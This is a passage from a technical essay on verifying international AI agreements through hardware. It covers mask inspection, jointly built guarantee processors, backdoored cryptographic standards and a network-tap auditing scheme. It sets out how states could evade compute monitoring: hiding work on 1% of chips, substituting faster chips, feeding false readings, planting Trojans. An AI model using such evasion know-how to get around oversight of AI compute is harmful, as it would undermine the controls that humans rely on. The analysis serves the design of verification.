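The inspector leaves with a single line of text, whereas an image of the mask for an 800 mm² processor would take up about five terabytes. The mask's pattern covers 12,800 mm², because it is four times as long and four times as wide as the printed circuit. At 50 nm per pixel, the image would have about five trillion pixels, stored at one byte each.

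Because the computer is sealed, it can use the fab's real optical model instead of a rough one. However, the Prover could supply a false model that makes an altered mask look correct. The inspector should therefore also record the model's hash and occasionally check the model's predictions against a wafer pulled from the production line.

False alarms need a separate procedure. If the instrument wrongly rejects 1% of good masks, a set of 50 has a 39% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Scanning rejected masks again would reduce this to about 0.5% if the errors were independent. If a mask failed twice, the two sides could together inspect a square 10 µm wide around the mismatch, which would expose about one part in 128 million of the pattern. A Verifier who could trigger this step at will might use it to examine the circuit piece by piece, so the agreement should limit how often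 it can happen.

There is no known public case of rival parties scanning a mask and comparing it with its data file behind an information barrier. Harack and colleagues point out that work on the equipment for verifying the INF Treaty began years before the United States and the Soviet Union signed it, so states that want an instrument for checking masks would have to start developing it well before they need it.

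### Who would have to trust the instrument

Both sides would have to trust the instrument. The Prover needs to know that it won't keep or transmit the image, and the Verifier needs to know that a reported match is correct. The customer also has a stake, because the instrument contains its chip layout. Either side could tamper with the instrument's computer if it supplied it, the Verifier by hiding a memory chip inside or the Prover by making the computer approve everything.

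One remedy is to build ten identical computers, pick one at random to use, and have the side that did not build them take the other nine apart. If the builder rigged one computer, there would be a 90% chance that the other side would take it apart. After use, the chosen computer would have to stay at the fab or be destroyed, since it might contain traces of the image.

The scanner is harder to check. An advanced one costs tens of millions of dollars, so nobody will buy ten and dismantle nine to check them. The main suppliers are American and Japanese, so a Chinese fab's operator would be suspicious of the scanner. Inspectors could test it on masks with known changes, but a rigged scanner could pass every test and still send a false image when it detected a particular mark.

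Researchers have built an information barrier for warhead inspections around a 6502, a 1970s processor with only a few thousand transistors. It is simple enough to examine thoroughly, and its designers could hardly have planned to deceive a future warhead inspection. But it would be far too slow to check masks, taking about 19 months for each one even at an optimistic 100,000 pixels a second. A newer trailing-node processor that handled 100 million pixels a second would need about 14 hours per mask, or a month for a set of 50, and ten of them could check the set in three days. Both sides would then have to trust the newer processor, which is a smaller version of the original problem.

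### A neutral inspecting body

Ilhan and colleagues suggest using neutral verification authorities to get around the industry's secrecy. The Chemical Weapons Convention already excludes citizens of the accusing and accused states from the team that carries out a challenge inspection. At a fab, a neutral team could examine the yield data and tell the rival state only whether the accounts balanced.

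This would reduce direct exposure to the rival, but the inspectors would still remember what they learned. Few people understand a leading-node process well, and most of them have worked for a chipmaker or toolmaker and may want to do so again. An agreement could ban inspectors from taking such jobs for several years, though that would make them harder to recruit.

Governments can also misuse a neutral inspection body. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. A state with leading-node fabs would have good reason to fear similar spying.

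Neutral laboratories that take chips apart need software trained on images of similar circuits, and those images are sensitive. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* proposes that the fab use a few real images to generate artificial ones with a heavily distorted design. The fab could then train the software itself and give the laboratory only the trained version. On real microscope images, software trained entirely on artificial images did better than software trained on a limited set of real ones. The laboratory would still see the circuits of any chip it opened.

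Another approach, federated learning, lets several laboratories train one program together by sharing updates to the program instead of their images. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) found that this improved performance, but that an attacker could reconstruct sensitive data from the updates. Withholding the images is therefore not enough to guarantee secrecy.

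### Sealed records

A fab could keep its records secret unless inspectors had a reason to open them. Harack and colleagues describe a cryptographic commitment, in which the Prover gives the Verifier the hash of a record now and can reveal the record later. If the Prover commits to many records, the Verifier can choose a few to open.

If a fab committed to the test records of all 180,000 dies it listed as failures in a month, inspectors could carry out the 17-die retest described earlier after opening less than 0.01% of the records.

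If the fab hashes a short record by itself, the Verifier may be able to work out the record from the hash. A percentage yield reported to one decimal place has only 1,001 possible values, so the Verifier could hash them all and see which one matched. The fab can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it and revealing that number only when it opens the record.

Commitments of this kind are used every day on the internet, and chemical inspectors use a physical version. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes splitting each sample into eight parts. Two are for analysis on site, four for outside laboratories if a dispute arises, one for the host government, and one for joint custody. A fab could store a few wafers or failed dies in the same way.

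Choosing where to keep the sealed data is difficult. If it stays at the fab, the Prover can destroy it and blame a fire. If an encrypted copy goes to an international body, someone might steal the key or eventually break the encryption. The body and the Prover could each hold a key, with both needed to open the file, but then the Prover could refuse to use its key. Old process settings may lose much of their value within a few years, whereas the layout of a military chip may need protection for decades. Storing the settings outside the fab and the layouts inside would therefore be sensible.

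### Checking a design that stays encrypted

Cryptography can even let a Verifier test a design without seeing it. In *BlindMarket*, Liu, Judson and colleagues (2026) built such a system for companies that buy ready-made circuit blocks. The buyer wants to know that a block works before paying, but the seller doesn't want to reveal the circuit until they've been paid.

The seller translates the circuit into a logical formula, D. The buyer writes a formula, P, for a property the circuit should have, such as "whenever reset is on, the counter is zero one tick later". Their computers then search together for a case that satisfies

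D and not P

using a protocol that keeps each side's formula hidden from the other. Such a case would be a violation of the property. If none exists, the circuit has the property for the number of clock ticks the two sides agreed to check. The buyer learns the answer and some public information, including the names of certain signals. The system verified 12 of the 13 designs on which the team tried it.

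The system from Liu and colleagues is closer to what an arms-control agreement needs than most earlier systems, which relied on a trusted third party or only simulated the circuit on chosen inputs. But Liu and colleagues assume that both sides follow the protocol, even if they try to learn more than they should. A seller could cheat by entering a clean design and delivering a different one, and a Prover hiding a Trojan would have a strong reason to do so. Preventing this would require extra checks that the paper leaves out.

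The time limit is another weakness. If the two sides check 100 clock ticks, the result covers only the first 100 nanoseconds of a 1 GHz chip's operation, so it would miss a Trojan that waits a millisecond before activating. The Verifier also has to think of the right property to test, and a saboteur will look for one it missed.

Size is probably the biggest obstacle for AI processors. The system stores the formula in two tables, each with one entry for every combination of a variable and a clause, so a formula with a million variables and three million clauses would need six trillion entries. Liu and colleagues shrink the problem by removing parts of the circuit that cannot affect the property, but the buyer must then reveal which signals the property concerns. The method looks more promising for a block that holds a root of trust than for a whole AI processor.

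Even a perfect check of the design file would not show whether the fab had built that design. To prove that it had, without revealing its manufacturing process, the fab would also need something like the mask instrument, and both checks would have to identify the file by the same hash. A fab that used an old process and a published design would have much less to protect.

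## Jointly building a trusted chip at a trailing-node fab

An old process and a published design would suit a small security chip much better than an AI processor. Several researchers therefore propose that rival states jointly build such a chip, called a guarantee processor, and put one beside each AI chip. The AI chip could stay as fast, secret and hard to inspect as before. Harack and colleagues describe it as being outside the trust boundary, which encloses everything that has to work as claimed. They say the arrangement would also let states monitor older AI chips and those too complicated to inspect.

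*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the basic design, called flexHEG. An AI chip, its memory and a guarantee processor share a tamper-proof enclosure, and the guarantee processor encrypts and signs data leaving the enclosure. Guarantee processors on thousands of devices can combine their records into one statement, for example that a company trained a model with fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) originally proposed a mechanism that would be fully open source and would withstand tampering even by states.

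### The chip's task

The states must first decide what the chip will do, because its task determines how fast and how large it must be. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares several positions for the chip. In the least demanding one, the chip replaces a data centre's removable management module and reads power meters, keeps time, stores logs and signs reports. A chip made at almost any node would be fast enough for this, but the module is not on the main data path, so an attacker could feed it false readings.

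In a stronger version, the interlock, all data entering or leaving the AI chip has to pass through the guarantee processor. Each guarantee processor creates a random key for its outgoing data and sends the encrypted key only to the devices allowed to receive that data. This lets the processors limit how many AI chips work together. Petrie and Aarne think the best place for an interlock is the network interface controller, which connects an AI chip to the rest of the cluster. Outside companies can already replace this component, and current models handle 800 gigabits, or 100 gigabytes (GB), a second.

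Harack and colleagues expect chips that inspectors can check to be slower, with the largest slowdowns in AI processors and the network hardware that connects them. The best position for a guarantee processor is therefore also one of the hardest to fill with a trailing-node chip.

The guarantee processor might also recompute some of the AI chip's work to check that the declared calculations were done. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match the speed of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, although they say a slower processor could be workable. Each unit performs about 12 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Nvidia's V100, made at 12 nm, performs 125 trillion on an 815 mm² die, so the guarantee processor would need roughly 75 mm² for this task alone.

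Much less is probably enough. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes about 2.1 billion operations, and a Blackwell chip can do this about a million times a second. With three multiply-and-add circuits running at 500 MHz, the guarantee processor could repeat one of these multiplications, chosen at random, every second. If the Prover has misreported 1% of the multiplications, the processor would have a 95% chance of finding a false one within five minutes (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This assumes that the processor receives the true inputs and results, which is harder to ensure than sufficient speed.

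### An existing design or a new one

Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to start with an interim standard based on existing technology. Commercial security chips would be the quickest to adopt, but their makers rush them to market, design them to resist attackers weaker than a state, and often tie the security functions to other proprietary parts. Buyers also can't easily judge how secure a chip is.

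Open designs avoid some of these problems. OpenTitan, which Google started in 2019, is a complete security chip with published logic, tests and software, and the Taiwanese company Nuvoton began making production chips from it in 2025. Caliptra, launched in 2022 by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is a smaller block that goes inside a data-centre chip. It checks the software that the host chip loads at start-up and signs a record of it. Ansari notes that the flexHEG proposal recommends designs like these as a basis for the guarantee processor.

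Neither OpenTitan nor Caliptra is ready to use as a guarantee processor. OpenTitan is far too slow to encrypt a 100 GB/s link. If a company builds Caliptra into a leading-node processor, inspectors face the same imaging problem, so the states would have to put it on a separate trailing-node chip. Both designs also began at American companies, so China might be reluctant to accept them without a long review.

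Publishing the logic also doesn't reveal the whole chip. Engineers need the fab's process design kit to turn the logic into a layout. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) lists the kit's contents, including standard cells, input and output circuits, memory blocks and design rules. Fabs usually share these under confidentiality agreements. OpenTitan's published logic, for example, relies on memory and analog circuits that the chipmaker supplies. A joint project would have to get permission to show these parts to both sides, or design its own.

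An entirely new design would let both states choose the features and assume a state attacker from the start, but it would also contain new mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to keep the processor core and encryption circuits that outsiders have already studied, and to design the connections, tamper sensors and update system jointly. Aarne and Petrie similarly think existing logic and software may be fairly easy to adapt and verify, while the physical defences may need a new collaborative design.

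### When the agreed design hides a weakness

Even if a fab builds the agreed chip exactly as designed, the design could contain a weakness that only one state knows how to exploit. Aarne and Petrie cite two American encryption standards in which people suspected the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, of planting a weakness.

One was DES, the cipher that the United States adopted in 1977. Its designers kept the reasons for its substitution tables secret, and critics feared a backdoor. Around 1990, academic researchers published a powerful attack and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. IBM later confirmed that its designers had known about the attack. DES's 56-bit key was too short, however, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a key in 56 hours.

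The other was Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator standardised in 2006. It used two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. If somebody had chosen them so that

P = d × Q

and kept the number d, that person could see about 32 bytes of output and predict everything that followed. The standard gave no convincing account of where the points came from. An inspector who compared the chip with the standard would have found a perfect match.

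Public review is the most obvious remedy. Harack and colleagues suggest rewarding people who find flaws, with larger rewards for each new version of the design. Rewards attract people who would not otherwise look, but a state that finds an exploitable flaw may value it far more than the reward and keep it secret. Both governments should therefore fund their own review teams, since each has a strong reason to find weaknesses that the other could use.

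Formal proof can rule out whole classes of error. Software can prove a property such as "no output depends on the secret key except through the signing circuit" for every possible input and state of the circuit, over any number of clock ticks. Aarne and Petrie mention seL4, the core of an operating system whose developers proved that the code follows its specification. As with the encrypted checks, somebody still has to choose the right property to prove. A circuit implementing Dual_EC_DRBG would have passed a proof that it followed the standard, because the flaw was in the standard. Proofs about a circuit's logic also don't rule out the key leaking through the chip's power use.

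The remaining remedy is to justify every design choice. Aarne and Petrie argue that detailed collaboration would expose a choice that one side could not defend over the alternatives. Fixed numbers need particular care. Designers often derive them from something familiar, such as the digits of pi, but there are many methods for doing this. If one set of numbers in a million has a weakness that only one side knows about, a designer on that side who tries a million methods has a 63% chance of finding such a set, and can then present the method as a natural choice. It would be safer for the two states to agree on the method first and then apply it to a random number to which both contribute.

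### Choosing the node

Petrie and Aarne suggest encrypting traffic with AES-GCM, which adds to the AES cipher a check that nobody has altered the data. AES handles 16 bytes at a time. The processor encrypts a counter and combines the result with the data, so it can do most of the work before the data arrives and use many circuits in parallel.

They estimate about 75 operations per byte, so a 100 GB/s link needs 7.5 trillion a second. An ordinary processor core that performed one operation per tick at 500 MHz would need 15,000 copies of itself. Dedicated circuits do far better. If a circuit has separate hardware for all 14 rounds of AES-256, a new 16-byte block can enter on every tick, and at 500 MHz it encrypts

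16 bytes × 500 million = 8 GB a second

Thirteen of these circuits can therefore keep up with the link. A smaller circuit that reuses one round 14 times would process only 0.57 GB a second, so the chip would need 175 of them.

The same method gives figures for other nodes. The table is based on 250,000 gates per circuit, gate areas of 0.5, 1.4 and 5 µm² at the three nodes, and 30% of the area left for wiring. The power column is based on 20 trillionths of a joule per byte at 28 nm. These assumptions are rough, and a good engineering team could improve on some of them.

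| | 28 nm | 65 nm | 130 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed clock | 500 MHz | 300 MHz | 150 MHz |
| AES-GCM circuits for 100 GB/s | 13 | 21 | 42 |
| Area of those circuits | 2.3 mm² | 10.5 mm² | 75 mm² |
| Power of those circuits | 2 W | 8 W | 17 W |
| SHA-3 hashing circuits for 100 GB/s | 36 | 59 | 118 |
| Assumed speed of one data lane | 25 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s | 3 Gb/s |
| Lanes to carry 100 GB/s | 32 | 80 | 267 |

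The hashing row would apply to a chip that only recorded traffic. SHA-3, a standard hash, takes 24 ticks to process 136 bytes. The older SHA-256 is slower per circuit, at one byte per tick, so the chip would need 200 SHA-256 circuits at 28 nm. Each block in a hash depends on the previous one, so the chip would have to hash packets separately and then combine the results.

Encryption's power use is acceptable even at 130 nm, since an AI chip draws 700 W or more. The main obstacle is the data lanes. Traffic flows both ways, and the processor needs connections to both the AI chip and the network, so a 28 nm version would need 64 lanes that can each send and receive. These would take up about 26 mm², assuming 0.4 mm² per lane. With encryption in both directions and about 5 mm² for a processor and memory, the chip would be roughly 35 mm². A 130 nm version would need more than 500 lanes, which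 is hardly practical.

Modern network links also use much faster lanes, so a newer chip would have to split each one into several slower lanes. The converter on the network side would handle only encrypted traffic, so neither party would need to trust it with the data, although it could still interrupt the traffic.

An older node does not necessarily make inspection faster. At the microscope speeds in the test by Puschner and colleagues, photographing one layer of the encryption circuits would take 87 hours at 28 nm and about 130 hours at 65 nm, because the slower 65 nm chip needs many more circuits. The 65 nm images are easier to interpret because fewer cells look alike, but designers of a 28 nm chip could exclude look-alike cells from the start.

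For an interlock, 28 nm or 22 nm is therefore probably the best choice. Both still use planar transistors, and fabs in several countries offer them. Chips made at these faster nodes would take more microscope time to inspect, with a single microscope needing about 55 days for one layer of the 35 mm² chip. For a chip that only stores keys and signs power readings, 65 nm or even 130 nm would be fast enough and easier to inspect.

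Faster connections would push the designers towards newer nodes. Nvidia's NVLink, which joins AI chips within a server, carries 900 GB/s on an H100 and would need 113 encryption circuits at 28 nm. The H100's memory moves about 3,000 GB/s and would need 375. Those circuits alone would fit in 67 mm², but moving that much data through a separate 28 nm chip would slow the AI chip badly. If the interlock cannot encrypt everything, Petrie and Aarne suggest authenticating randomly chosen parts of the traffic, which takes much less computation but doesn't keep the rest secret.

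### The host country

The host government can expel observers, seize the masks or order the fab to help it cheat. The company's home government may have similar influence. For example, TSMC, a Taiwanese company, has a 28 nm and 22 nm plant in Kumamoto, Japan, that depends on American, Dutch and Japanese equipment. Few people in Beijing would consider that location neutral. Singapore has better relations with both sides, and UMC has a 22 nm and 28 nm plant there, but UMC is also Taiwanese.

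The fab's location matters less if the states need the fab only briefly. Making 20 million chips of 35 mm² would take about 11,700 wafers at 90% yield. The example fab could start that many wafers over five weeks, compared with ten days for the 10 mm² chip considered earlier. The states could order spares in the same run and store them in both countries, so the host would have less power to threaten supply later. The states would still need new runs as the number of AI chips grew.

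They could also split production between a Chinese and an American fab. If each device contained a chip from only one of the fabs, a single dishonest government could compromise half the devices. Putting a processor from each fab in every device would protect against that but make the design more complicated.

### Approving the chip for release

The *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* notes treat the destructive analysis of chips as shared quality assurance that does not depend on the manufacturer's honesty. A release procedure based on that idea could work as follows:

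1. Both states record the hashes of the agreed design, software and mask files.
2. The fab makes a pilot batch under the oversight planned for full production. Aarne and Petrie recommend this because the batch then tests the oversight as well as the chip.
3. Each state draws chips at random, takes some apart and attacks the rest. It commits to its findings before seeing the other side's, so neither laboratory can adjust its report.
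4. Independent researchers receive randomly selected chips and rewards for successful attacks.
5. If both states approve, the fab starts full production with the same masks. If either finds a serious flaw, the engineers correct it and return to step 1.

Repeating the procedure would require new masks and another pilot batch, which might take four to six months at 28 nm, plus the time for the attacks. This delay would create strong pressure to release a chip with a known but apparently minor flaw, so the states should agree beforehand on which flaws would stop production.

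Software updates can change the chip's behaviour after release. Petrie and Aarne propose that the chip accept an update only if enough of the parties named in advance have signed it, and that it refuse to return to an older version with known flaws. If both states have to sign, neither can add a surveillance function alone, but either can block a repair. The agreement could guarantee a permanent fallback version with reduced performance, so that neither state could shut down the other's chips completely. However, any weakness in the fallback could then be patched only with the user's cooperation.

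### One processor from each bloc

States that cannot agree on a design could each supply their own. In Aarne and Petrie's version, two blocs design and make separate processors to the same specification, everything passes through both, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor would then have no effect unless the other processor behaved the same way. Countries outside the two blocs could also trust the device if they believed the blocs would not collude.

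Getting the two processors to produce identical outputs is difficult. Each needs random numbers for encryption, so they would have to combine their numbers and use the same result. They would also have to process packets in the same order. If an ordinary fault caused a mismatch once every ten years on each device, about 27 devices would lock every day in a data centre with 100,000 of them. Devices would therefore have to repeat a failed comparison before locking. Even then, one bloc could sabotage the other's AI work by making its own processor produce different outputs.

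Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers, with the device following any two that agree. The device would then tolerate one faulty processor, but rival states would have to find a third supplier that both believed was independent.

A circuit that checks whether two streams match is simple enough to inspect thoroughly. Each bloc could add its own, and data would leave only if both circuits detected a match. But somebody who opened the device could bypass the comparison circuits with a wire. Aarne and Petrie therefore conclude that even paired processors need an enclosure that both blocs trust. They suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's, so that an attacker would have to get through both.

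The enclosure may be the weakest part of the scheme. It might contain a fine conducting mesh whose electrical properties change when it is cut, along with sensors that destroy the keys or disable the AI chip. It also has to let out up to 1,200 W of heat. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, that have the highest rating under the main US standard for such hardware. Nobody has publicly broken these devices, but Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. An enclosure that reliably shows signs of tampering would be easier to build than one that prevents it, and might be enough if inspectors visited regularly.

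Pairing would also double the cost of the processors. In Aarne and Petrie's example, security costs rise from 5% to 10% of the price of the AI chip, which they do not consider prohibitive.

### Precedents

The United States has long made trusted chips, but only with people it had chosen to trust. In 2004 the defence department and NSA set up the Trusted Foundry programme around IBM's fabs, where staff with security clearances made chips for weapons and intelligence systems. A Chinese inspector would see an American clearance as a reason for suspicion. The programme also depended heavily on one company. When IBM transferred its chip factories in 2015 to GlobalFoundries, which the government of Abu Dhabi owned, the department risked losing its only trusted source of leading-edge chips.

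NSA's new guidance on custom chips provides a framework for cases in which trust cannot be maintained throughout a chip's life. Rambus notes that the guidance does not replace the Trusted requirements. This framework is closer to what rivals need, although the government using it is again a friendly customer.

Open fabrication kits are a better precedent for sharing a design. In 2020 Google and the American fab SkyWater published a kit for SkyWater's 130 nm process, and kits for 180 nm and another 130 nm process followed. Engineers can use these kits to publish a chip's complete layout as well as its logic, so anyone can compare the chip with the layout. Students and small companies have made many chips this way. The best-known open kits are for nodes too old for the interlock in the worked example, so a joint project at 28 nm would need a fab to publish its kit or show it to both sides.

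Andrew Huang's Baochip-1x, which TSMC makes at 22 nm, shows that an inspectable security chip is commercially possible at that node. The source code for most of its computing logic is published, and its package allows infrared inspection from behind. Huang reduced the cost by adding his processor to a chip that another company was already planning to make. The internal connections, analog circuits and some other parts remain closed, and an arms-control chip would have to be more open than this.

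Huang's earlier handheld device, Precursor, instead runs its processor on an FPGA, a chip whose owner can rearrange the logic after manufacture. Petrie and Aarne suggest FPGAs for some of the guarantee processor's work, because the chips' regular structure may make them easier to inspect. A saboteur at the fab also doesn't know where the owner will place each part of the circuit, which makes many Trojans impractical. But an FPGA needs far more area and power than a chip with fixed logic for the same task, so it would suit the checking logic better than encrypting a fast link.

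Rival governments have jointly developed verification equipment, such as the American and Russian instruments for inspecting warheads, but no rival states are known to have jointly designed and manufactured a security chip.

### How long it would take and what it would cost

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a project outside the main chip companies could develop a working system for $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the parts are as follows.

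| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Studying existing processors | 2–4 |
| Designing the guarantee processor | 10–40 |
| Adapting a tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Recording and checking an AI chip's calculations | About 24 |
| Checking whether those calculations follow the rules | 14 or more |

The total is roughly 50 to 90 person-years, or $15 million to $27 million in salaries at $300,000 per person-year. If a 28 nm wafer costs $3,000, the 11,700 wafers in the earlier example would cost $35 million, or less than $2 per chip. Testing, enclosures and installation would probably cost much more.

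Petrie and Aarne think deployment could take two to four years if the parts fit easily into existing hardware. Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic in 2024, estimating that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Building the mechanism into new AI chips would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years, including one to four years to change the design and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones.

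These estimates mainly cover engineering. Two rival governments would also have to choose a fab, review the design and settle disputes about test results. Even one failed pilot batch could use up half a year. Four years would therefore be a good result for a joint chip, and two years seems plausible only for an interim version adapted from existing hardware.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, but that schedule has probably slipped. They mentioned a prototype that takes detailed power measurements, but as of December 2026 no known public prototype combines a guarantee processor, an interlock and a secure enclosure on a leading AI chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists thoroughly reviewed open-source security hardware as still needing research.

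Some researchers doubt that a jointly trusted chip is the right goal. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) cite the survey by Ilhan and colleagues and point out that nobody can patch a Trojan in a chip's doping or a substituted die after deployment. Ansari objects that a single guarantee processor, though easier to protect than security features spread throughout an AI chip, is also a single point of failure.

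### What the guarantee processor cannot know about the AI chip

Even a perfect guarantee processor would monitor the AI chip mostly from outside. An interlock can track what data enters and leaves, and when, but not what happens to it in between, unless it can read the AI chip's memory. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might falsify those readings, because they pass through several other components on the way. Nvidia's current security mode also blocks outside devices from reading the memory directly, so Nvidia would have to change that mode.

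If the Prover used 1% of each AI chip for an undeclared job, every declared calculation could still be correct, so repeating a random sample of them would not reveal the job. The job would add about 7 W on a 700 W chip, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. Across 100,000 chips, the hidden work would equal 1,000 chips running full time. The interlock might still stop the results from leaving, unless the Prover could disguise them as permitted output.

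The guarantee processor also cannot confirm that the AI chip matches its agreed design. If the Prover secretly made a version twice as fast, the processor might record all the declared operations without detecting how much capacity was left over. The Verifier would need another way to determine the chip's true speed, such as testing randomly chosen samples.

The guarantee processor also cannot report on an AI chip that doesn't contain one, such as a chip made from dies that a fab hides by understating its yield. To find such chips, the Verifier still needs the production accounts or intelligence.

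## Verification schemes that need no jointly trusted chip

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that rival states don't need a chip that both of them trust. Each state would check copies of the same data using chips that only it has to trust. Both sides would have to trust only simple physical parts, such as glass fibres, one-way links and guarded rooms. If the paper is right, a jointly built guarantee processor isn't worth the effort.

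### Why a jointly trusted chip may be out of reach

Cankaya advises researchers to give low priority to processors that two rival states could both trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics and, by Cankaya's account, succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers still have no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no hidden weakness. Even a trustworthy chip depends on other chips. A device that reads data from a fibre, for example, needs a fast signal processor to turn light into bits, and securing the supply of that processor takes years even when only one country has to trust it.

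This record shows that proof is hard to get, but an agreement may not need it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more hopeful about simple monitoring devices. It suggests that states could agree on one open design, oversee its manufacture and take apart a random sample, although it warns that this would be challenging. The dispute is partly about how much doubt a state would accept. A government might tolerate a 1% chance of a backdoor in a power meter but not in a device that handles its most valuable AI models.

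### Copying the data and checking it separately

Cankaya's design starts with a group of AI servers that can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables. For a service that answers users' requests, the group could be as small as a few hundred AI chips. The checks would work as follows:

1. An optical splitter sends a copy of the light in the cable to a network tap, a recording device that the Verifier supplies. The simplest splitter is a pair of glass fibres fused together, which either side can examine under a microscope.
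2. The tap computes hashes of the traffic without interpreting it. Its circuits are fixed and it runs no software, so there is little to attack.
3. The hashes leave on a fibre with its own splitter, which gives the Prover a copy. The Prover recomputes the hashes from its record of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
4. A relay supplied by the Prover converts the light into an electrical signal and back again, so that only the agreed data goes through. Another splitter lets the Verifier's device confirm that the relay left the hashes unchanged.
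5. The Prover keeps the original traffic and a list of what each part contains.
6. Later, the Verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link. The Prover loads the matching data into a sealed audit room inside its own data centre.
7. At least three small computer clusters, trusted respectively by the Prover, the Verifier and a third party, repeat the calculation and check it against the rules. A result leaves the room only if the clusters agree, and it normally contains just the hashes they checked.

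If the Prover cannot supply data that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the repeated calculation gives a different answer, or the clusters disagree, the two sides have to investigate. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the Prover can tolerate a rival's device in its building because the Prover receives a copy of every bit the tap sends out.

The audit clusters need fast AI chips, which a state may be unable to make itself. Cankaya would put each fast, untrusted chip under the control of a small trusted one. The small chip passes on the inputs but withholds the Prover's claimed answer so that the fast chip can't copy it. It then compares the claimed answer with the fast chip's result. The trusted chip only has to move data and compare numbers, so it can be very simple. An earlier research project, TrustGuard, built a prototype of a similar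 checking circuit with 3,543 lines of design code.

The physical barriers matter as much as the electronics. Guards or cameras would record who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, sensors would detect suspicious radio signals or sound, and inspectors would examine random samples of the optical parts. For the AI servers, Cankaya thinks it is more realistic to keep any hidden communication below about a kilobit a second than to eliminate it. The audit room needs much stricter protection, because the Verifier's computers there handle the Prover's models and customer data. The room may contain only three racks of equipment, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre.

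### How many calculations to repeat

The sampling formula for altered chips also works for records. If the Verifier checks 3,000 random records and finds no violation, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% break the rules. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 AI chips process 17 billion requests a day, so the Verifier would check about one request in 5.7 million.

0.1% of 17 billion requests a day is still 17 million. With 100,000 checks, the limit would fall to 0.003%, or about 510,000 requests a day. Negotiators would have to decide how many undetected violations to accept, as they would for hidden chips.

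Repeating a calculation is most useful if an honest Prover always gets the same result. AI chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the last digits. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya found that a trained model's calculations can be reproduced exactly if the Prover records a few settings. Most of these, such as the hardware and software versions, rarely change. The exception is the batch size (the number of requests the chips process together), which takes one number per calculation to record. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a method that tolerates small differences. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, it limited the unexplained information in the output to under 0.5% of the theoretical maximum.

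One critic of Cankaya's draft objected that exact repetition requires every piece of software to stay reproducible through every update. The critic later accepted that this was manageable for running models but not for training them, where each step depends on the one before. Cankaya suggests checking only how models are run at first, and auditing newly trained models until checks on training are ready.

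The proposal is less developed on false alarms. A mismatch could come from a faulty chip, a software bug or a violation. If one in 10,000 honest calculations gave a different result when repeated, 100,000 checks a day would produce ten false alarms, and a Verifier who got used to dismissing them might also dismiss a real violation. Cankaya says the two sides need to test the system for common faults and agree on an investigation procedure, but leaves the procedure to others.

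### What to store and what to sample

The amount of data depends on where the taps are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the traffic between an AI chip and its memory or neighbouring chips at terabytes (TB) a second, and the traffic at a server's network connection at about 100 GB a second. Storing all the data from one tap would fill a 1 TB drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds.

| Location of the tap | Data rate | Data per day | Practical approach |
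|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip's connections | 1 TB/s or more | At least 86,000 TB per tap | Sample |
| Server's network connection | About 100 GB/s | 8,600 TB per tap | Sample or process immediately |
| Data centre's outside connection | About 80 GB/s for 200,000 chips | 6,900 TB for the whole site | Hash everything, and let the Prover store the originals |

A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, with eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. Taps on all of them would produce about 108 million TB of data a day. If each tap could store 1 TB a day, it would keep only ten seconds of each day's traffic, or about 0.01%.

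The last row uses assumptions from Cankaya and colleagues, whose gateway hashes everything that enters or leaves a data centre. If each chip produces 2,000 word fragments a second and each fragment is sent in about 200 bytes of formatting, 200,000 chips send out 80 GB a second. That is less than the traffic at a single server's connection in the row above. If the tap made one 32-byte hash per megabyte, the Verifier would store about 220 GB of hashes a day. The real figures could be higher, because Cankaya lists the mix of traffic at a data centre's boundary as an open question.

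Training is harder to monitor this way because most of the useful evidence is in the traffic between chips. The monitored group would have to include the whole training cluster, or the Verifier would have to sample the internal cables. Tapping the fastest connections would be especially hard because Nvidia's links between chips are proprietary and the memory is in the same package as the processor.

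### What chip production would still have to show

Cankaya's scheme doesn't require proof that an AI chip contains no Trojan, because the evidence comes from the cables and from repeated calculations, not from the chip's reports about itself. This would spare leading-node fabs some of the most intrusive checks, since inspectors would not need to compare the masks for AI processors with an agreed layout, take finished processors apart to look for hidden circuits, or control how the factory creates secret keys.

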